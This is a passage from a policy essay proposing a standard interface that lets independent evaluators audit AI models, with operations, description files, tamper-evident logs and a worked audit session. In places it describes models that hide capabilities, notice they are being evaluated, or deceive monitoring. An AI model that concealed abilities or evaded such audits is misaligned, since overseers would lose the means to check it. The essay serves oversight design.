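The first version let manufacturers choose among several ways of sending signals through the connector, so test tools had to support them all. Regulators required a single method only from the 2008 model year. Manufacturers may also define their own additional codes, which can be kept secret, much like JTAG's private instructions.

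Manufacturers must give independent repairers the information they need to use the diagnostic system. They may protect genuine trade secrets, but Congress addressed disputes over these by barring manufacturers from withholding anything they give to their own franchised dealers. Similar reasoning supports the Commission's power to ask for employee-level access, because a company can't easily claim that something is too sensitive for an inspector if its staff use it every day.

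The port has two weaknesses that also matter for AI. It reports what the manufacturer programs the car's software to measure, so it did not expose Volkswagen's emissions fraud, although all the company's cars had one. Researchers found the fraud by measuring exhaust on the road. An open port also helps attackers. In 2015, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, operated a Corvette's brakes remotely through an insurance device plugged into its port. An AI interface couldn't be this open, but the law could still set a standard format and limit who may use it.

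### Researchers' access to platform data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act deals with a closer problem, in which outsiders study a service that runs on a company's own servers. It covers very large platforms and search engines, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and offers two routes. Researchers can get data that is already public directly from the platform. Since October 2025 they have also been able to request non-public data through a national regulator, in these steps:

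1. The researcher applies to the regulator, which checks the applicant's independence, funding and data security.
2. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a reasoned request that specifies the data and the interface.
3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It may do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets.
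4. A platform that objects must propose another way to provide the data or other data that would serve the same purpose.
5. The regulator decides within another 15 days.

This procedure takes the choice of researcher away from the company, which the Code of Practice does not do for AI evaluators. The fourth step is especially useful because it requires a company that cites secrecy to offer an alternative.

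The interfaces have worked less well, at least for public data. Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok's Research API*, checked TikTok's interface against videos that volunteers had shared with them. The interface returned no details for one video in eight, including some advertisements and official TikTok videos, and the researchers could find no clear reason. They noticed the gap only because they had a separate list to compare. An AI evaluator would likewise need a test with a known answer to find out whether an audit interface was leaving things out.

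Enforcement has been slow. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. That December it fined X €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing researchers, after a case that took two years. An AI evaluator who waited two years for access would probably be testing a model that the developer had already replaced.

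## What a standard audit interface would specify

Several groups had written rules for outside testing of AI models by late 2026. Most cover how evaluators should behave, how deep an audit should go, or how to design a test. They include much less about what the developer's side of the interface must do.

### What existing efforts standardise

AEF-1 is the closest thing evaluators have to a common standard. Conrad Stosz and colleagues wrote it for the AI Evaluator Forum in 2025 to set minimum operating conditions for an independent evaluation, including enough access, freedom to choose methods, and openness about results and conflicts of interest. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped to develop the standard, has published how it applies these conditions. It asks for a version of the model without safety filters or safety training, and it reports which versions it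 received and whether its access was insufficient. Developers may identify confidential business information for redaction, but they may not redact a finding for being unfavourable.

Charnock and colleagues quote AEF-1's condition on access: "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". This is a sensible principle for a contract, but it isn't specific enough for two engineers working separately to build compatible systems.

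Brundage and colleagues instead define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence an audit can support. The levels apply to audits of a whole company, and each requires more time and access than the one before. The costs are very rough estimates, and the dates are forecasts made in January 2026 that assume early investment.

| Level | Length | Access to models | What the audit could still miss | Estimated cost | Feasible |
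|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Black-box, with chains of thought, logits and filters that switch off | Undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box, with all safeguards removable | Sophisticated fraud, hidden training runs | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box, for all models | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
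| AAL-4 | Continuous | Weights, training data and tamper-evident logs | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. These levels are easy to confuse with Charnock and colleagues' access levels, but their contents differ. For example, AAL-1 includes logits, while AL1 doesn't even include log-probabilities.

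Writing in May 2026, Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for giving outsiders access to AI systems. They call for common tiers and definitions, and for agreed ways to grant, secure, monitor and revoke access. Their list of controls is specific enough to build an interface from.

Evaluators also share software for running tests. A proposal on the website of BSI, the British standards body, mentions two open-source tools, Inspect and Moonshot, in connection with the work of government safety institutes. Inspect, which comes from UK AISI, lets an evaluator write a test once and run it on models from many companies, but Inspect can use only the functions that each company's API offers. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator*, a 2026 paper, compared tools for the supervised trials that the EU's AI Act provides for and found gaps in the evaluators' tools too. One tool,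 COMPL-AI, takes outside contributions through its code repository but has no stable interface for other people's tests.

### What standards bodies were writing in 2026

Most work at standards bodies concerns test methods. In April, Singapore put forward ISO/IEC 42119-8, an international standard for benchmarking and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). IMDA and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) presents it as the first international standard for testing generative AI. ISO/IEC says the standard covers systems that take text prompts and return text. A working group has prepared a draft. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), nine countries and the EU agreed on guidance for evaluators on automated tests.

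Other documents standardise a company's own processes. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) announces a standard for quality management in companies that make high-risk systems. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), from a European standards body, comes closer to specifying an audit interface. A company turns its legal duties into machine-readable measurements, and software takes those measurements repeatedly and updates the system's compliance status. But an outside assessor starts with the report this software produces rather than with access to the model.

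NIST plans a testing standard that avoids technical detail, because AI and the methods for testing it are changing so fast.

None of these efforts appears to define a common format for requests to a model, a file that describes what the model exposes, or a check that the interface itself works, though chip standards have equivalents of all three.

### A specification, part by part

A full specification would have eight parts. Researchers have already proposed some of them for AI, and others follow from what worked in electronics.

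| Part | Status | What the standard would fix |
|---|---|---|
| Core operations | Operations proposed, compulsory common format inferred from electronics | Requests that every covered developer must support |
| Deeper operations | Operations proposed, common format inferred | The form of each request, for developers that offer it |
| Description file | Inferred | What a model exposes, in a form that software can read |
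| Version identity | Proposed | A label on every response for the system that produced it |
| Authentication and expiry | Proposed | Who may do what, and until when |
| Logs | Proposed | What the interface records, and who can read it |
| Protected execution | Proposed | Where the evaluator's code runs, and what may leave |
| Interface tests | Inferred | How an evaluator checks all of this before relying on it |

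**Core operations.** JTAG required only three instructions, and an AI standard should also start small. Five operations have good evidence behind them and don't require the weights to leave the developer's servers:

- draw many answers to a prompt, with chosen sampling settings;
- score an answer that the evaluator supplies, and return its total log-probability;
- return the raw chain of thought, and continue from text that the evaluator has written or edited;
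- switch between the release version, the same version without filters, and a helpful-only model;
- fine-tune a temporary copy on the evaluator's data.

Fine-tuning goes beyond both AL1 and AAL-1. It belongs in the core because it has revealed abilities that prompting did not, and because companies have sold it to ordinary customers for years.

Returning one total per answer also limits what scoring reveals about the model. An evaluator using Carlini and colleagues' method to find a width of 8,192 would need scores for about 8,192 tokens on each of 8,192 prompts. That is about 67 million requests, which would take more than three and a half years at 50,000 a day.

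**Deeper operations.** Reading activations, changing them and computing gradients would be optional, as JTAG's self-test instructions are. A developer that offered any of these operations would have to use the standard form. If a developer has used an operation to support a public safety claim, it should be required to offer that operation.

**Description file.** Chip makers publish a file for each chip so that software can adapt a test to it. A file for an invented AI model might contain:

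| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | model-x-2026-11-03 |
| Versions | Release, filters off, helpful-only |
| Deeper operations | Read and change activations, no gradients |
| Places to read | By relative depth, in steps of 5% |
| Software around the model | Web search (can be switched off), no personalisation |
| Rounding | Two decimal places |
| Limit | 50,000 requests a day |

Specifying layers by relative depth lets an evaluator reuse a test on different models without learning each model's design. A request to read activations 60% of the way through would go to layer 48 in a model with 80 layers and to layer 24 in one with 40, and the developer's software would do the conversion.

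The entry for surrounding software matters because ordinary APIs hide much of it. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce a chatbot's behaviour with the controls its API offered. It lists what lies between the model and the user: routing between models, document retrieval, rules for tools, personalisation, and editing of the answer.

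**Version identity.** Every response would carry Facchini's proposed version label, with separate hashes for the weights and each part of the surrounding software. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that a finding should apply only to the version, components and uses that the evaluator examined. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop holding.

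Applied strictly, these rules would void an audit whenever someone corrected a spelling mistake in the system prompt. A standard could avoid this by matching each kind of change to a response. New weights would require a new evaluation, a new filter would require rerunning the filter tests, and a small edit to the prompt would require repeating a short set of questions. ETSI's specification already has triggers for reassessment, some scheduled and others tied to events such as a drop in performance.

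**Authentication and expiry.** Hurel and colleagues propose hardware security keys, only the permissions the work requires, and credentials that expire automatically. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) proposes access that lasts several years, under written terms that cover renewal. The two proposals are compatible if each credential expires after one evaluation and the evaluator keeps the right to request a new one.

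**Logs.** GovAI warns that giving a developer too much control over an evaluator's notes or records could undermine the evaluator's independence. Private test questions also need protection. SecureBio withholds some questions from everyone else to check whether a model has merely learned the known ones, which works only if the developer doesn't keep the questions sent to its servers. The developer could therefore see only the type and number of requests, while a neutral party stores their contents in encrypted form.

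Neither side should be able to change the log afterwards. A standard method is to give each entry a hash that also covers the hash before it:

H(k) = hash(entry k, H(k − 1))

If somebody altered entry 40, its hash and every later hash would change, so an evaluator who had kept the last hash would notice. Brundage and colleagues mention tamper-evident logs only at AAL-4, where the logs cover a company's whole infrastructure, but a log of one evaluator's session would be far simpler.

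**Protected execution.** The description file would state whether each operation runs through a remote interface, in a secure enclave or in a room at the developer's site, and how large a result may leave.

**Interface tests.** *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) lists cases in which a platform gave outsiders faulty access by changing its algorithm without notice during a study, delaying promised data, or supplying data with errors that undermined published research.

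To guard against accidental faults, the developer could serve a small public model through the same interface, and the evaluator would compare the results with those from its own copy. If the interface returned a log-probability of −4.61 for an answer and the evaluator's copy gave −2.30, the interface would be understating the probability tenfold. Matching results would show that the software works, but a dishonest developer could still run different software for the real model. The statistical checks for substituted models would have to cover that case.

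### One session, from request to deletion

Suppose an accredited evaluator wants to know whether an unreleased model hides its hacking ability. The scores and deadlines are invented.

1. The evaluator reads the description file and requests all five core operations, 60,000 answers, ten rounds of fine-tuning and 20 business days.
2. Both sides sign the standard terms. The developer issues a key that carries these permissions and expires after day 20.
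3. On day 1, the evaluator tests the interface on the public model and records the hashes of the system under test.
4. By day 9, the helpful-only version has solved 40% of the hacking tasks and a fine-tuned copy 65%. The evaluator reports the higher score to the developer within the agreed number of hours, a duty that Hurel and colleagues propose for dangerous capabilities.
5. On day 10, the evaluator asks to suppress the activations linked to evaluation awareness and repeat the tasks. The developer refuses because this would reveal how one of its research tools works.
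6. The developer has two days to give reasons and propose an alternative. It offers to run the test itself and report the score. The evaluator objects that it could not check the result, and the dispute goes to an adjudicator. Other tests continue, and the days lost on this one are added to the end.
7. Three days later, the adjudicator rules that the developer may keep the tool and the activations on its servers, but the evaluator must choose the prompts, set the strength of the change and receive the model's answers.
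8. The developer checks the draft report for errors and marks trade secrets. The evaluator decides what to publish and states whether any redaction affects the conclusions.
9. The key expires. The developer deletes the fine-tuned copies and the test questions but keeps the audited version for a retest. The evaluator deletes its data, except for transcripts that support its findings, which the neutral party stores for a year. Both sign a statement that they have done this, since neither can prove a deletion.

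The adjudicator in step 6 is the hardest institution to supply. Brundage and colleagues propose rapid, independent mediation, but a mediator can't impose a decision on a developer that prefers delay. A regulator with the power to demand access could. Where no such regulator exists, the contract could name an arbitrator in advance, with engineers who are cleared to see the disputed material. Kalkar and colleagues describe adjudication bodies for AI evaluation as nascent, so somebody would have to set one up.

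If the developer ignored the ruling, the evaluator could still draw a conclusion from the refusal. Brundage and colleagues recommend drawing adverse inferences, as in financial auditing, when a company withholds access without adequate justification. In this case, the report might assume that the model hides some of its ability. That would be unfair if the refusal were reasonable, so the adjudicator should rule first.

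### Where the comparison with chips breaks down

Someone testing a language model often has neither the known faults nor the known correct answers that a chip tester uses. Maths problems and hacking tasks with a hidden password do have correct answers, but a test of whether a model is loyal to its users does not.

AI systems also need more repeated testing than chips. A permanent defect in a chip gives the same wrong bit each time. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, from Fathom, a group that advocates independent verification, points out that an AI system can give different outputs to the same input, so one successful test verifies little and the evaluator has to repeat it.

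An AI interface can therefore guarantee much less than a chip's test port. It can deliver a test correctly and return the result accurately, but the value of the result depends on whether the evaluator asked a good question.

Chip makers also wanted test access because it saved money in their factories, and an AI developer has no comparable production line. If an interface cost $5 million to build and saved the developer $50,000 per audit, the developer would need 100 audits to recover the cost. Standard terms would save some negotiation, as Charnock and colleagues note, but probably not enough for companies to adopt a demanding interface without pressure. Brundage and colleagues suggest using government purchasing and insurance to give companies a commercial reason. For example, a company that could not sell to a health service without an audit would have a reason to make audits cheap.

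Electronics standards also had more time. IEEE 1500 took eight years from working group to approval, while an AI model may be obsolete within a year. The lists of useful operations have already changed. Casper and colleagues did not list raw chains of thought separately in 2024, but Charnock and colleagues included them in the most basic level of access in 2026. Sampling, fine-tuning and reading activations, however, appear in proposals from 2023 to 2026, which suggests part of the list is stable enough to standardise.

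### Whether to require the interface now

Legislators could require a specific interface, require a result such as adequate access and leave the means to developers, or wait.

Acting now risks locking in a bad design. Some of the interface's operations could go out of date, even though it leaves the choice of tests open. If future models reasoned in activations instead of text, a compulsory chain-of-thought function would have nothing to return. A law could reduce this risk by requiring an interface but leaving the list of operations to a technical standard reviewed yearly, much as American car law left the details of the diagnostic port to engineers.

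Cost is a good reason to exempt small developers. Even an AAL-1 audit could cost more than a start-up can afford, and the interface would add to the expense. Brundage and colleagues suggest counting a company as leading if, in the past year, it has produced a system within three months of the state of the art. Exempting smaller companies would miss some risky uses. As Kalkar and colleagues observe, the same model might draft emails for one company and screen job applicants for another, and only the screening may need an independent check. The company that screens applicants usually didn't train the model and can't give an evaluator access to it. The model's developer would have to let that company's evaluator use the interface, so covering the largest developers would also help with audits of smaller firms.

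Open-weight models, which Hurel and colleagues left out of their study, need a different rule. Anyone with enough computing power can already run all the deeper operations on them, so an access key that expires would be pointless. Their developers could instead publish a description file and hashes, so that evaluators could check whether a commercial service runs the published version. Evaluators would still lack some things, such as training data and earlier checkpoints. A mandate that applied only to closed models would also give companies a small reason to publish weights to avoid it.

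Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a checkbox exercise, which is probably the most serious objection. An interface standard is especially easy to misuse in this way because a company could pass every technical check and still have a dangerous model. Any certificate should therefore cover only the interface, and the law should forbid companies to present it as evidence of safety.

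Requiring only a result avoids lock-in and suits companies with unusual systems. The EU's Code of Practice takes roughly this approach, but the evaluator and developer can disagree about what "adequate" means until the time for testing has run out. A standard core would settle the most common disagreements in advance, and the general duty would cover the rest.

Waiting would let legislators learn from the first evaluators to work inside OpenAI, and from pilots such as Connecticut's, which lets the state select up to five organisations to assess AI systems. But OpenAI largely set the terms on which those evaluators work, and Kalkar and colleagues fear that such arrangements will become normal before anyone has designed better ones. Developers would also keep building incompatible tools, which would be more expensive to replace later.

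Legislators have a good case for requiring the five core operations, the description file, version labels and interface tests now, if the duty covers only the leading developers. Most of these use functions that companies already have, and an error in a file format is easy to correct. The case is weaker for access to activations and gradients, where tools for interpreting models have had mixed results and the risk of leaks is greater. Legislators could first require developers to pilot those operations, then make them compulsory if the pilots reveal faults that the core operations miss.
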